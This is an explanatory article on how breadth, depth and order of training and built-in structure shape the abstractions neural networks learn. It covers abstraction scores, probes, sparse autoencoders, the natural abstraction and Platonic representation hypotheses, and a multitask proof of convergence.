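# How prior experience and knowledge shape the abstractions that neural networks learn

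## What an abstraction in a neural network is and how it is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. It transforms an input, such as an image or a passage of text, through a series of layers into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Its designers choose its general form and its training data, but they do not normally specify which concepts it should use. Instead, it forms its own internal variables during training. Some of these match concepts that people use, such as the shape of an object or the language of a sentence, while others match nothing that people have a word for. Which variables form depends on the training data, the order in which the data is presented, and the structure that the designers build in. Researchers disagree about how much each of these matters.

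### How training shapes a network's representations

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning system by four components. The architecture is the form of the function the system learns. The data are the examples it learns from. The task is an objective, usually a number called the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right ones. The learning rule sets how the weights change in response to the objective.

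Consider a small network whose task is to name the shape in pictures of red and blue squares and circles. Its weights start out random, and its first answers are no better than guesses. For each batch of pictures, the training program computes the loss and then the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Each weight then takes a small step in the opposite direction:

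new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

After thousands of such steps, the network names the shapes correctly. A researcher can record every weight and gradient along the way, so nothing about the process is hidden, as Simon and colleagues stress. The outcome is still hard to predict because so many weights interact.

When the trained network processes a picture, each unit in a layer takes a particular value. Together, these values are the network's representation of the picture. If a layer had only two units, each picture would be a point on a plane. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, so each picture is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, often as a direction in this space. For example, redder items might lie further along one direction.

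Shape and colour are latent factors, the underlying variables that generate the pictures. The network receives only pixels as input, and in this example it is trained with labels for shape but not colour. Many networks train with no labels for latent factors at all. They may still encode these factors, and Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) proved one reason why in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*. Suppose that items vary in squareness and redness, and that a network must answer several yes-or-no questions about them from noisy observations. Each question corresponds to a straight line across the plane of squareness and redness, and the answer depends on which side of the line the item lies. A network that performs these tasks as well as possible gives the probability of a "yes" for each question. This probability is close to one half when the item is near the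 line and close to 0 or 1 when it is far away, so it determines the item's distance from the line. The distances from two lines that cross determine the item's position in the plane, and therefore its squareness and redness.

If a network gives good probabilities on at least as many independent tasks as there are latent factors, the factors can therefore be estimated from those probabilities, and so also from the internal state that produces them. The proof requires noise because without it every answer would be exactly 0 or 1 and would carry no information about distance. The proof covers ideal classifiers, but the recurrent networks and transformers that Vafidis and colleagues trained on such tasks also encoded the factors along consistent directions. When there are many more tasks than factors, these directions become nearly perpendicular, and researchers call such a representation disentangled.

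Prediction alone can have a similar effect. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports on networks that learned only to predict the next symbol in a sequence from a hidden process. A linear map plus a constant shift could recover the best available beliefs about the state of that process from the networks' activity. But accurate prediction does not guarantee such an outcome. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) describes networks that receive a state and a move and predict the resulting state. Infinitely many internal arrangements solve this task perfectly, and the networks reliably learned one that mirrored the layout of the environment only when the task included long enough moves. The necessary length grew in proportion to the size of the environment.

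### Memorised cases and shortcuts

An abstraction is an internal variable that represents what many cases share and leaves out the rest. For example, an abstraction of shape takes the same value for a red square and a blue one. A network can label all its training pictures correctly without having such a variable.

A network may simply memorise, giving each kind of item its own unrelated position with the right answer attached. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020), a study of monkeys' brains and simulated networks, analyses this case. If the positions are random and the units numerous, a linear classifier can separate any grouping of the items, even one as arbitrary as red squares and blue circles against everything else. But a classifier fitted to only some of the conditions performs at chance on the others. Bernardi and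 colleagues therefore count a variable as abstract only if a linear classifier for it also works on conditions left out of the fitting.

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data because of an accident in that data. If every square in the training set is red and every circle is blue, a network can learn to name shapes by their colour, and it will then call a blue square a circle. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) gives a practical example, with classifiers that use a language model's activity to estimate how well a language learner writes. The classifiers worked on the collections of texts used to fit them but failed on others, which suggests that they relied on traits peculiar to the collections used to fit them. Memorised cases and shortcuts both tend to fail on kinds of input that were absent from training. Correct behaviour on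 such inputs is called out-of-distribution generalisation.

### The abstraction score

Suppose that a layer has two units and that the four kinds of item have these average positions:

| | Circle | Square | Square minus circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Blue | (0, 3) | (1, 4) | (1, 1) |

Among red items, the square lies two steps to the right of the circle. Among blue items, it lies one step right and one step up. The abstraction score for shape is the cosine similarity between these two circle-to-square vectors, (2, 0) and (1, 1). Their dot product is 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2. Their lengths are 2 and √2, which multiply to about 2.83. The score is 2 divided by 2.83, or about 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees.

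A score of 1 means the direction is the same in both colours, 0 means the two directions are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. At −1, the change that turns a circle into a square among red items turns a square into a circle among blue ones. Bernardi and colleagues introduced the measure as the "parallelism score". Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) use it in *How are linear representations learned?* to track abstraction in artificial networks during training.

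The score is below 1 because the shape direction differs between red and blue items. The average of the two directions, (1.5, 0.5), is the part that does not depend on colour. Adding (0.5, −0.5) to this average gives the direction for red items, and subtracting (0.5, −0.5) gives the direction for blue items. This correction is an interaction between shape and colour, and without it the score would be exactly 1. Yang and colleagues treat the interaction as noise and the shared part as signal.

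The abstraction score is useful in practice because it measures how much of the separation between two classes a linear probe keeps on items unlike those it was fitted on. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a concept can be read from a network's activity. It multiplies each unit's value by a coefficient, adds the results and compares the sum with a cut-off. A probe for shape fitted only on the red items above uses the value of the first unit, ignores the second, and puts its cut-off at 1, halfway between red circles and red squares. On blue items, its sum averages 0 for circles and 1 for squares. The classes are still in the right order, but they are 1 apart instead of the 1.41 that separates them along their own direction. The abstraction score is the ratio of the first distance to the second.

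The old cut-off would now fall exactly on the average blue square and misclassify about half of the blue squares. Yang and colleagues therefore move it to the midpoint between the two blue classes, here 0.5, so that the test concerns only the direction. If the readings scatter around their averages in a bell curve, the share of errors on blue items is approximately

Φ(−dα / 2σ)

where d is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, α is the abstraction score, σ is the scatter of blue items along the probe's direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a scatter of 0.5, the probe in the example misclassifies about 16% of blue items. A score of 1 would reduce this to 8%, and a score of 0 would raise it to 50%, which is chance. Below 0 the probe does worse than chance. Distance and scatter matter as well, though: if the blue classes were ten times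 further apart, errors would be vanishingly rare at the same score of 0.71.

Real networks often fall short of a perfect score. Yang and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, on computer-generated images of solid objects. Its score for shape rose and fell, then levelled off well below 1. They also derived a law that predicts the final score from the training data. The score applies to a single network, so comparing two networks requires other measures.

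### What probes and sparse autoencoders can show

Linear probes are a standard tool, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) names work by Alain and Bengio in 2017 as an early influential example. An accurate probe shows that information about a concept is available in a simple form, but not that the concept is abstract. Bernardi and colleagues demonstrated this with a network trained on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was greater than four. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. Probes could decode all 35 from the last hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 0.96, but only probes for the two groupings in the network's task generalized to digits they had not been trained on.

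The monkeys had to keep track of which of two sets of rules was in force. On trials where they made mistakes, probes for the current rule set generalized less well to new conditions in all three brain areas studied, while ordinary decoding accuracy did not change significantly.

A probe may reach high accuracy even on an untrained network. A sufficiently large network with random weights produces so many combinations of its inputs that a probe can recover almost any smooth variable from them. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) measured this effect with DINOv3, an image model, on generated scenes of people and animals. Probes on the trained model explained 88% of the variance in the figures' positions. Probes on the same architecture with random weights explained 33%, which rose to 66% when the probe's settings were better tuned.

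Kutluozen and colleagues then fitted probes on scenes in one visual style and tested them on another. The correlation between estimated and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one. For the small animal figures, the correlation was still about 0.76 for the trained model but dropped to around zero for the random one. Transfer is thus the more demanding test, and it gives better evidence that the network has learned what the probe detects. When no second style is available, a probe still needs a baseline. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports a consensus that accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a declared control, such as a probe fitted to randomised labels.

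A failed probe is weak evidence that a concept is absent, because the network may encode the concept along a curve or in superposition, which means that it packs more concepts into a layer than the layer has units. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that when a hundred out of a million possible concepts are active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 units to recover them and a linear one needs about 20,000. A typical layer has 4,096 units, which is enough for the nonlinear method but not for the linear one. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the concept. Researchers can test this by changing the activity along the probe's direction and observing the output. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites work that steers language models in this way.

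With a probe, researchers can only look for concepts they have already thought of. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get round this limit. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the first network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called its dictionary. Its training objective favours accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions at once. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each direction and try to identify what they have in common. For the coloured shapes, they would hope to find one direction for "square" and another for "red". But a dictionary with a separate direction for "red square" can also reconstruct the activity, using one active direction instead of two.

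*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all very frequent ones. The fourth recovered 43%. The paper also used activity from real language models to compare ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which some components stayed at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, and the ordinary ones scored 0.90. A plausible label for a direction is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the corresponding concept.

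Repeating the training offers some protection against unreliable features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the language model GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. On average, a feature from one autoencoder reappeared in about three quarters of the others. Many features recurred almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The stable features held most of the information needed to reconstruct the layer's activity and predict the next word, while the unstable ones responded mainly to surface details such as fragments of words. Even so, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders fail when familiar concepts occur in new combinations, mostly because the autoencoders learn the wrong directions for the concepts. Searching carefully for the directions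 present in each input did not help when the search used the learned directions, but it worked almost perfectly with the true ones.

### Breadth, depth, order and built-in structure

The phrase "prior experience and knowledge" covers four things. Breadth of experience is how many tasks, situations or kinds of data the training covers. The network in the example would gain breadth if it also trained on green triangles or photographs of road signs, or learned to name colours. Depth of experience is how much training the network has had within one field. A million more squares and circles, some with rounded corners and some slightly squashed, would add depth but very little breadth.

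Order is the sequence in which the network is trained on its data. The same pictures can be shuffled, or all the red ones can come before any blue one. Each update starts from the weights left by earlier updates, so two networks trained on the same pictures in different orders can end up different. Built-in structure is what the designers fix before training. A convolutional network, for example, does not have to learn separately that a square on the left and a square on the right have the same shape. Such structure gives a network an inductive bias, a tendency to learn some generalisations over others that fit the same data equally well.

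The breadth, order and depth of training often vary together. A language model trained on general text and then medical text differs from one trained only on medical text in breadth and order, and perhaps also in depth if the total amount of training is the same. To show that one of these caused a result, an experiment has to hold the others constant.

There are four main views of what determines a network's abstractions. The first is that the world does, and networks with broad enough experience learn the same abstractions because they are modelling the same reality. A second, rival view is that abstractions reflect the particular data a network was trained on and the order in which it learned them. A third is that built-in structure and knowledge of the domain matter most. A fourth is that the path of training can leave even an accurate network with disordered concepts. All four can be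 partly true together. For example, shape and colour may be real factors in the world, a training set may correlate them, convolution may make shape easier to detect, and an unlucky training run may still leave a network with one direction for red squares and a very different one for blue squares.

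## The view that broad experience leads networks to the same abstractions

A network with narrow training can perform well using almost any internal variables, including shortcuts that happen to fit its data. Each new kind of data or task makes some of those variables useless. On the view that the world determines abstractions, the remaining variables match real structure, so networks with broad enough experience learn roughly the same concepts even if their designs and training data differ. People learn from the same world, so they should recognise many of these concepts too.

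### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, set out one version of this view in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). A gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, yet predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. Billions of variables could affect the speed of a sled, but controlling about a dozen of them is enough to get a consistent speed. In both cases, only a tiny part of the information in a system matters far away from it, where "far away" can mean distant in space, later in time, or separated by many steps of cause and effect. Wentworth defines abstractions as summaries of that small part.

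Chaos is one reason so little information matters at a distance. When balls bounce around a box without losing energy, each collision roughly doubles any uncertainty about where a ball is heading. After thirty doublings, an uncertainty of a nanometre has grown to about a metre. Nobody can then predict the individual balls, but their number, total energy and the volume of the box have not changed. The ideal gas law is based on these quantities.

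In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth describes a more general result, the telephone theorem, which covers worlds where things directly affect only their neighbours. If a system sits inside a long series of nested shells, any influence it has on the outside must cross every shell. Far enough out, the only information left is what each crossing preserves almost perfectly. A signal that lost 1% of its strength at each crossing would have about 0.004% left after a thousand crossings.

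The hypothesis has three parts. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that is relevant far from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that many kinds of learners use approximately the same summaries. If all three hold, AI systems will have concepts such as "tree" and "person" in a form that people can locate, which would make it much easier to give those systems goals about things people care about.

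The three parts need separate evidence. The telephone theorem supports abstractability, but Wentworth acknowledged in the interview that the mathematics did not yet address which agents would use these abstractions. The theorem also leaves out mathematical concepts such as groups, which seem as natural as any. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical review that formally proves the telephone theorem, also separates the claim that learners share abstractions from the claim that redundant information is the right description of those abstractions.

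The discussion below *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* summarizes an early test of abstractability, which used a large, randomly wired network of variables with simple linear relations and random noise. Two distant regions, each with 110 variables, shared only about 3 to 10 dimensions of information, depending on how one counts. Replacing one of the regions with a different one left two of the three main dimensions unchanged. Wentworth's slides for the Topos Institute talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* show how steeply the strength of such links can fall from one to the next. The strongest has a value of about 598,000, and the next three have values of 121, 0.19 and 0.001.

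This test could not assess human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network. To test that, Wentworth suggested simulating ordinary objects and finding the combinations of starting positions and speeds that most affect the final state. If human concepts are natural, each combination should correspond roughly to one object. A reader built a simple version with hundreds of particles, but the attempt was inconclusive because the calculated sensitivities exploded even in an arrangement that looked stable.

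Wentworth and David Lorell later treated convergence mathematically in *Natural Latents* (2025). They give two conditions under which a variable in one learner's model is sure to have a counterpart in another's. The gear illustrates both. Either half of the gear is enough to determine its angle, and once the angle is known, the jostling of atoms in one half gives no further information about the atoms in the other. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent, and learners with different models of the same data can translate it into each other's terms.

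Not every system has a natural latent. Suppose a hidden mechanism makes two coins agree three times out of four. The coins are related, but exactly what relates them can't be determined from either coin alone, so they have no exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell note that the interesting cases in practice are usually approximate, and that sometimes even an approximate natural latent does not exist. Their result therefore supports convergence only for the parts of the world that have natural latents, and how much of the world does is an empirical question.

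### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In machine learning, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes that networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the world, and the hypothesis is that a network that models enough of them ends up modelling the world itself. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this convergence.

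The multitask argument is that each task rules out some ways of representing the input. A network that names shapes can discard colour unless it must also name colours. The more tasks a network must do, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. More data has a similar effect, because every example is a further constraint. Huh and colleagues count predicting the next word of varied text as a large set of tasks.

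According to the capacity argument, larger networks are more likely to learn the same representation because they are more likely to be able to express the best one and to find it. A small network may be unable to express it, so two small networks may settle on different approximations. The argument assumes that a single best representation exists and that it is nearly the same for networks with different objectives.

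A network with a billion weights can also express countless needlessly complicated solutions. The simplicity argument is that training still favours simple fits to the data, partly because engineers penalise large weights and partly for reasons inherent in deep networks. Huh and colleagues hypothesise that this preference grows stronger with network size. For two networks to converge in this way, however, the same solutions must be simple for both, and which solutions are simple may depend on the architecture.

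Huh and colleagues also work out what the shared representation could be in an idealised world. This world is a sequence of discrete events, and every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the similarity that it learns to assign to observations a and b equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

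PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

For example, if a and b each make up a tenth of observations, they would form 1% of nearby pairs by chance. If they actually form 5%, their PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. Pictures and descriptions correspond one to one, so pairs of descriptions occur as often as the matching pairs of pictures. A network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text therefore learn the same similarities.

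Different kinds of real data do not always carry the same information. Touch conveys the shape of an object but not its colour, and it is hard to see how a picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues suggest that the information two kinds of data share limits how far networks trained on them can align. They also restrict the hypothesis to systems that perform many tasks, because a program that predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane. They point out that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could lead to human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

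Researchers dispute how far real models have converged, notably Gröger and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. But even perfect agreement between networks would not establish what their representations are about. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic interpretation. It argues that representations cannot converge to the supposed endpoint, the probability distribution over events, because that distribution is not itself a representation. This objection is partly about wording, since the PMI similarities are a specific representation of some of the statistics of events.

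*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a harder problem, known in philosophy as the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal variable is active for every red square in a data set where all squares are red. It could stand for "square", "red" or "square or red". Even if two networks arrange all the items in exactly the same way, comparing the arrangements does not show which of these the variable stands for. The paper suggests that strengthening the hypothesis may require examining how systems use their representations in tasks.

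### A proof for networks that perform many tasks

The proof by Vafidis and colleagues, which recovers an item's latent factors from its distances to several boundaries, makes the multitask argument exact for one class of problems. Each item has a position x in a space with one dimension per latent factor. A network receives a series of noisy observations of x, passed through a fixed function that may bend and mix the factors but never makes two positions look the same. Each task corresponds to a flat boundary. The network has to give the probability that x lies on the positive side, where

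c · x > b

Here c is the boundary's normal, a vector perpendicular to it, and b is an offset that shifts the boundary away from the origin.

The theorem holds when there is noise, there are at least as many tasks as latent factors, and the normals span the space. Under these conditions, any system that gives the best possible probabilities must encode the best estimate of x in its internal state. If its outputs use a standard S-shaped function, a linear probe can closely approximate that estimate from the internal state.

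The proof works backwards from the probabilities. After t observations with noise of size σ, the best probability for a task is

p = Φ(d√t / σ)

where d is the distance from the estimated position to the boundary and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Inverting Φ recovers the distance from the probability.

Take two latent factors, a single observation and noise of 0.2. One boundary has the normal (1, 0), the other has the normal (0.6, 0.8), and both offsets are zero. Suppose that the best probabilities are 0.841 and 0.964. The inverse of Φ gives 1.0 and 1.8, and multiplying by 0.2 gives distances of 0.2 and 0.36. The estimated position therefore satisfies two equations:

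x₁ = 0.2

0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 0.36

Putting 0.2 into the second equation gives 0.12 + 0.8x₂ = 0.36, so x₂ = 0.3 and the point must be (0.2, 0.3). Either task alone would leave the point undetermined, because the first probability fits every point with x₁ = 0.2 and the second fits a line of points, including (0, 0.45) and (0.5, 0.075).

A second network might have different tasks, whose boundaries have the normals (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). For the same item, the network's probabilities correspond to distances of 0.3 and 0.34, and the only point that fits both is again (0.2, 0.3). Both networks must therefore encode the same two numbers even though they have no task in common, which is how the theorem supports the case for convergence. Vafidis and colleagues conclude that the diversity and comprehensiveness of tasks is the key factor behind convergence.

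The proof needs noise to make the probabilities vary with distance, and how much they vary depends on the amount of noise. With noise of 0.2, a point 0.2 from a boundary gets a probability of 0.841 and a point 0.4 away gets 0.977. With noise of 0.02, both probabilities are 1 to more than twenty decimal places.

Vafidis and colleagues tested these predictions on recurrent networks, which read their input step by step and carry an internal state from one step to the next. In each trial, a network received 20 noisy observations of a point in a square, scrambled by a second network with fixed random weights. After training, the researchers fitted a linear probe for the point's position on three quadrants of the square and tested it on the fourth. The probe explained 96% of the variance in the fourth quadrant, compared with 97% for a probe fitted on all four. Because of the noise, no method could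 explain more than about 97.6%.

They then varied the number of latent factors. Probes transferred badly when there were fewer tasks than factors and much better once there were at least as many. In recurrent networks, the improvement was abrupt when there were few factors and more gradual when there were many. Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, did almost perfectly as soon as the number of tasks matched the number of factors. Their directions for different factors were also nearly perpendicular at that point, although the theorem guarantees this only for randomly oriented boundaries and many more tasks than factors.

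In practice, recurrent networks trained without noise did not form the two-dimensional sheet of stable states in which the other networks stored an item's position. Extra noise during training lowered accuracy on the tasks to just over 90% but made the probes transfer better. With enough noise, networks trained on 3 tasks matched networks trained on 12.

### How far the theorem reaches

No real network gives exactly optimal probabilities. Vafidis and colleagues show that if the errors on different tasks are independent and average out to zero, the error in the recovered position shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so quadrupling the number of tasks roughly halves it. But the tasks in a real network share hidden units, and a flaw in those units could push many answers in the same direction, causing an error that adding tasks would not remove.

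Requiring a network's answers to be optimal also puts little constraint on its earlier layers. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth concedes that an optimal system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out and have what looks like pure noise in between. The theorem rules this out only for the internal state that feeds the outputs directly. Wentworth expects the rest of the structure to come from robustness, because training tends to find solutions that still work when the weights or the data change slightly, and such solutions may favour natural abstractions. The theorem does not address how training selects among good solutions.

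The tasks must span the latent factors, and a large number of tasks does not ensure this. A hundred parallel boundaries would reveal one coordinate very precisely and leave the other unknown. The items must also vary enough. In the experiments, correlations between the two factors of up to 0.97 made little difference to how well probes transferred, but performance dropped sharply when the correlation was perfect.

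The network also has to answer the tasks together. Vafidis and colleagues trained a recurrent network on two tasks whose boundaries cross at right angles, with a signal on each trial indicating which task to perform. One task was to report which of two inputs was larger, and the other was to report whether their sum was positive. The network learned a separate one-dimensional solution for each task in a different region of its activity, and the two original inputs could not be recovered. Broad experience can therefore produce separate solutions if the input always indicates which one is needed. Language models fall somewhere in between, because they give probabilities for every possible next word at once, but the preceding text often indicates the kind of task.

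The theorem covers only the latent factors on which the tasks depend, so a network trained on tasks about shape and colour need not encode weight. Vafidis and colleagues expect richer tasks to produce finer-grained representations, and they predict that learners facing similar tasks will converge. People write the text, take the photographs and choose the labels from which networks learn. Two networks could therefore share human concepts because people chose the tasks for both, whether or not the world favours those concepts. Support for the stronger view would require evidence that the same factors emerge from tasks that people did not select.

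### Whether abstractions depend on the observer

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis argue that abstractions depend on the observer's senses, scale and goals, so learners agree only when they are already alike. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera will not form a concept of blue, however long it observes the world. The observer's position can also matter. If a house transmits a television programme in one direction and its occupants' heart rates in another, observers in those two directions receive different information, and Wentworth accepts that they may form different abstractions.

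Even in physics, the source of the hypothesis's best examples, a description can depend on a choice of scale. The entropy of a gas depends on how many arrangements of its particles are compatible with its large-scale state. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so physicists have to divide their range into cells before they can count the arrangements, and classical mechanics does not determine the size of the cells. Most data sets reflect a similar choice, because they come from instruments built to record things at scales that interest people.

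A small game can isolate the effect of goals. An agent moves around a grid of six by six pixels and can turn each one black or white. Under one set of rules, it scores for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. Under another, with the same grid and the same senses, it scores for black pixels in the central four-by-four square and white pixels around the edge. An agent with limited memory would benefit from forming the categories "top" and "bottom" under the first rules and "centre" and "edge" under the second.

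Wentworth replies that senses and goals affect which abstractions a learner uses but not which ones are available. In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth gives the examples of a prehistoric tribe near the equator that has no concept of snow because it has never encountered any, and an alien that has observed Earth but has no concept of trees because it does not care about anything on the planet's surface. Wentworth expects the available abstractions to be approximately discrete, so that no other natural concept lies arbitrarily close to "tree". Similarly, when data points form six clumps, one clustering algorithm may find all six and another may merge them into two or three groups, but there is no continuous range of results in between.

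Wentworth accepts that a capable system could use quite different abstractions, but argues that it would need far more computation or data. It might simulate the world particle by particle, which would take an exponentially large amount of computation, or it might need exponentially more training data. Natural abstractions require far less, so nearly all highly capable systems should use them. Even a system whose goals concern the exact positions of particular atoms would need concepts such as "gear" and "tree" to plan effectively.

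The argument from efficiency works well against absurd alternatives. In the pixel game, it explains why an agent would use two categories instead of 36 separate rules. But it does not determine whether those categories are top and bottom or centre and edge, since both pairs are efficient. Polynesian navigation is a real example from the same comments. Traditional navigators steer between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars. Western anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, although it was sometimes imaginary, and the navigators found Western maps just as hard to follow. The two groups use different abstractions that both work, even though they share the same sea, stars and kind of brain.

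One commenter therefore distinguished two hypotheses. The "useful" abstraction hypothesis is that the world has a manageable number of good abstractions, while the "unique" one is that it has a single natural set that everyone will find. The navigators fit the "useful" hypothesis much better.

Broad experience can lead learners with different goals to more similar abstractions. An agent that had to play the pixel game under many scoring rules would do best to track each pixel's row and column, from which it could work out any of the categories. But the agent would need enough capacity to do this. Another commenter pointed out that a summary of a system depends on what the summary is for only if it has to leave something out. When even the most compact full description is too large for a learner to hold, the learner's goals determine which parts it keeps.

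### Whether learners need similar priors

A prior is what a learner assumes before it sees any data, and an inductive bias acts as one. Wentworth accepts that learners with sufficiently different priors might not converge, but expects data to outweigh the difference for an extremely wide range of priors. Suppose one learner starts out treating a true hypothesis as a thousand times less likely than its rival, while another treats the two as equally likely. Each new observation is twice as probable under the true hypothesis as under the rival. After ten observations the first learner gives the two hypotheses about even odds, and after twenty it favours the true one by about a thousand to one. By then the second learner favours it by about a million to one, so both are nearly certain.

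This works only if the data distinguish the hypotheses. If each observation is equally probable under both, the first learner's odds stay at a thousand to one against the truth forever. Similarly, if a network has seen only red squares and blue circles, shape and colour always vary together, so the data don't favour either and the network's inductive bias determines which it uses.

The way children learn words suggests that human learners start with strong preferences. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth notes that a baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. If each image contains a million bits, learning to recognise apples by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples, so the baby must already favour a small number of candidate concepts. Wentworth suggests that these candidates are natural abstractions. But the baby and the adult who teaches it also have similar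 brains, so their shared candidates could come either from the world or from inborn preferences that a neural network would lack.

Data are least able to override a prior when the prior concerns a learner's internal structure. Wentworth stresses that the hypothesis is about the structures that systems use internally, and that two systems could make identical predictions with very different structures. If two structures predict an observation equally well, that observation can't favour either one, so the choice between them has to depend on something else, such as a preference for simple or robust solutions. The simplicity bias that Huh and colleagues appeal to is a prior of this sort, so their explanation of convergence requires learners to share at least that bias from the start.

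## The view that abstractions mirror the data and the order in which it was learned

Training data are never an even sample of the world. Some things are common in them and others rare, some nearly always occur together, and a network is trained on some before others. On the second view, a network's concepts reflect these features of its training, so networks with different training end up with different concepts even if all of them are accurate. An extreme case is a language model trained only on old texts, whose concepts would differ from those of a model trained on modern ones.

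In its strong form, the view is that the details of training determine which abstractions a network has at all. In its weak form, it is that networks with similar tasks form similar abstractions, but the details of training determine how consistent and prominent each one is. Most of the controlled experiments address the weak form, and they do not by themselves show that prominence matters.

### How inputs and labels set the final abstraction score

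Yang and colleagues give the most exact account of how data affect an abstraction. Their law uses only two properties of the data to predict a simple network's abstraction score for shape at the end of training.

Each of the four kinds of coloured shape has an average position in the inputs, in the targets (the outputs the network should produce) and in the hidden layer between them. In each, the four positions split into an overall average, a part that depends only on shape, a part that depends only on colour, and an interaction that depends on the combination. The strength of a part is its squared length.

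As before, the direction from circle to square is the shape part plus the interaction for red items and minus it for blue ones. If the two parts are perpendicular in the hidden layer, the cosine similarity between these directions is the shape strength minus the interaction strength, divided by their sum. Dividing top and bottom by the shape strength gives

score = (1 − r) / (1 + r)

where r is the strength of the interaction divided by the strength of shape. The final score therefore depends on how fast the two parts grow during training. Each part grows at a rate proportional to

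a × b × h / (1 + γh)²

where h is the part's strength in the hidden layer, a is its strength in the inputs, b is its strength in the targets, and γ is a positive constant. A part that is missing from either the inputs or the targets does not grow. The denominator slows growth because the output layer can already reproduce most of the target once a part is strong, which leaves little error to correct.

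Late in training h is large, so the denominator is roughly γ²h² and the growth rate is proportional to a × b / h. When something grows at a rate inversely proportional to its size, its square increases steadily. After long training, h² is therefore proportional to a × b × time, and the starting value no longer matters. Dividing the result for the interaction by the result for shape cancels the time. It shows that r² equals the interaction-to-shape ratio in the inputs multiplied by the same ratio in the targets. Calling the square root of that product s gives the law:

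final score = (1 − s) / (1 + s)

For example, let the interaction be 0.25 times as strong as shape in the inputs and 0.16 times as strong in the targets. The product is 0.04, so s is 0.2 and the final score is 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.67. The same formula gives 0.60 for the raw inputs and 0.72 for the targets, so the network's score is between the two.

Suppose the labels have one number for shape and another for colour. Replacing a circle with a square changes the shape number by the same amount in both colours, so the targets contain no interaction. The product is then zero and the final score is 1, however strong the interaction in the inputs. If the labels instead make the four combinations unrelated classes, each with its own output, the interaction in the targets is exactly as strong as the effect of shape. With the same inputs, s is then √0.25, or 0.5, and the final score is 0.33.

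People can design labels in this way, but a language model's target is the next word. Yang and colleagues note that the interaction in such targets may be far from negligible, because the next word is effectively drawn at random from many possibilities. A high score then depends on the inputs having a clear structure of their own.

### The law's assumptions and the path to the final score

The law describes a network with one hidden layer that only multiplies and adds, trained on two factors with two values each. All four combinations must be equally common, and the shape, colour and interaction parts must be perpendicular. They were not quite perpendicular in the example that introduced the abstraction score, so the formula would have given 0.67 instead of the true 0.71. With ReLU, a common activation function, the final score depends more on the inputs and less on the labels, so even labels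 that name each factor separately do not guarantee a score of 1.

Another assumption is that the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer, as if they learned much faster than the other weights. Yang and colleagues checked this by training small networks in which both sets of weights learned at the same rate. The scores differed early in training but became close later.

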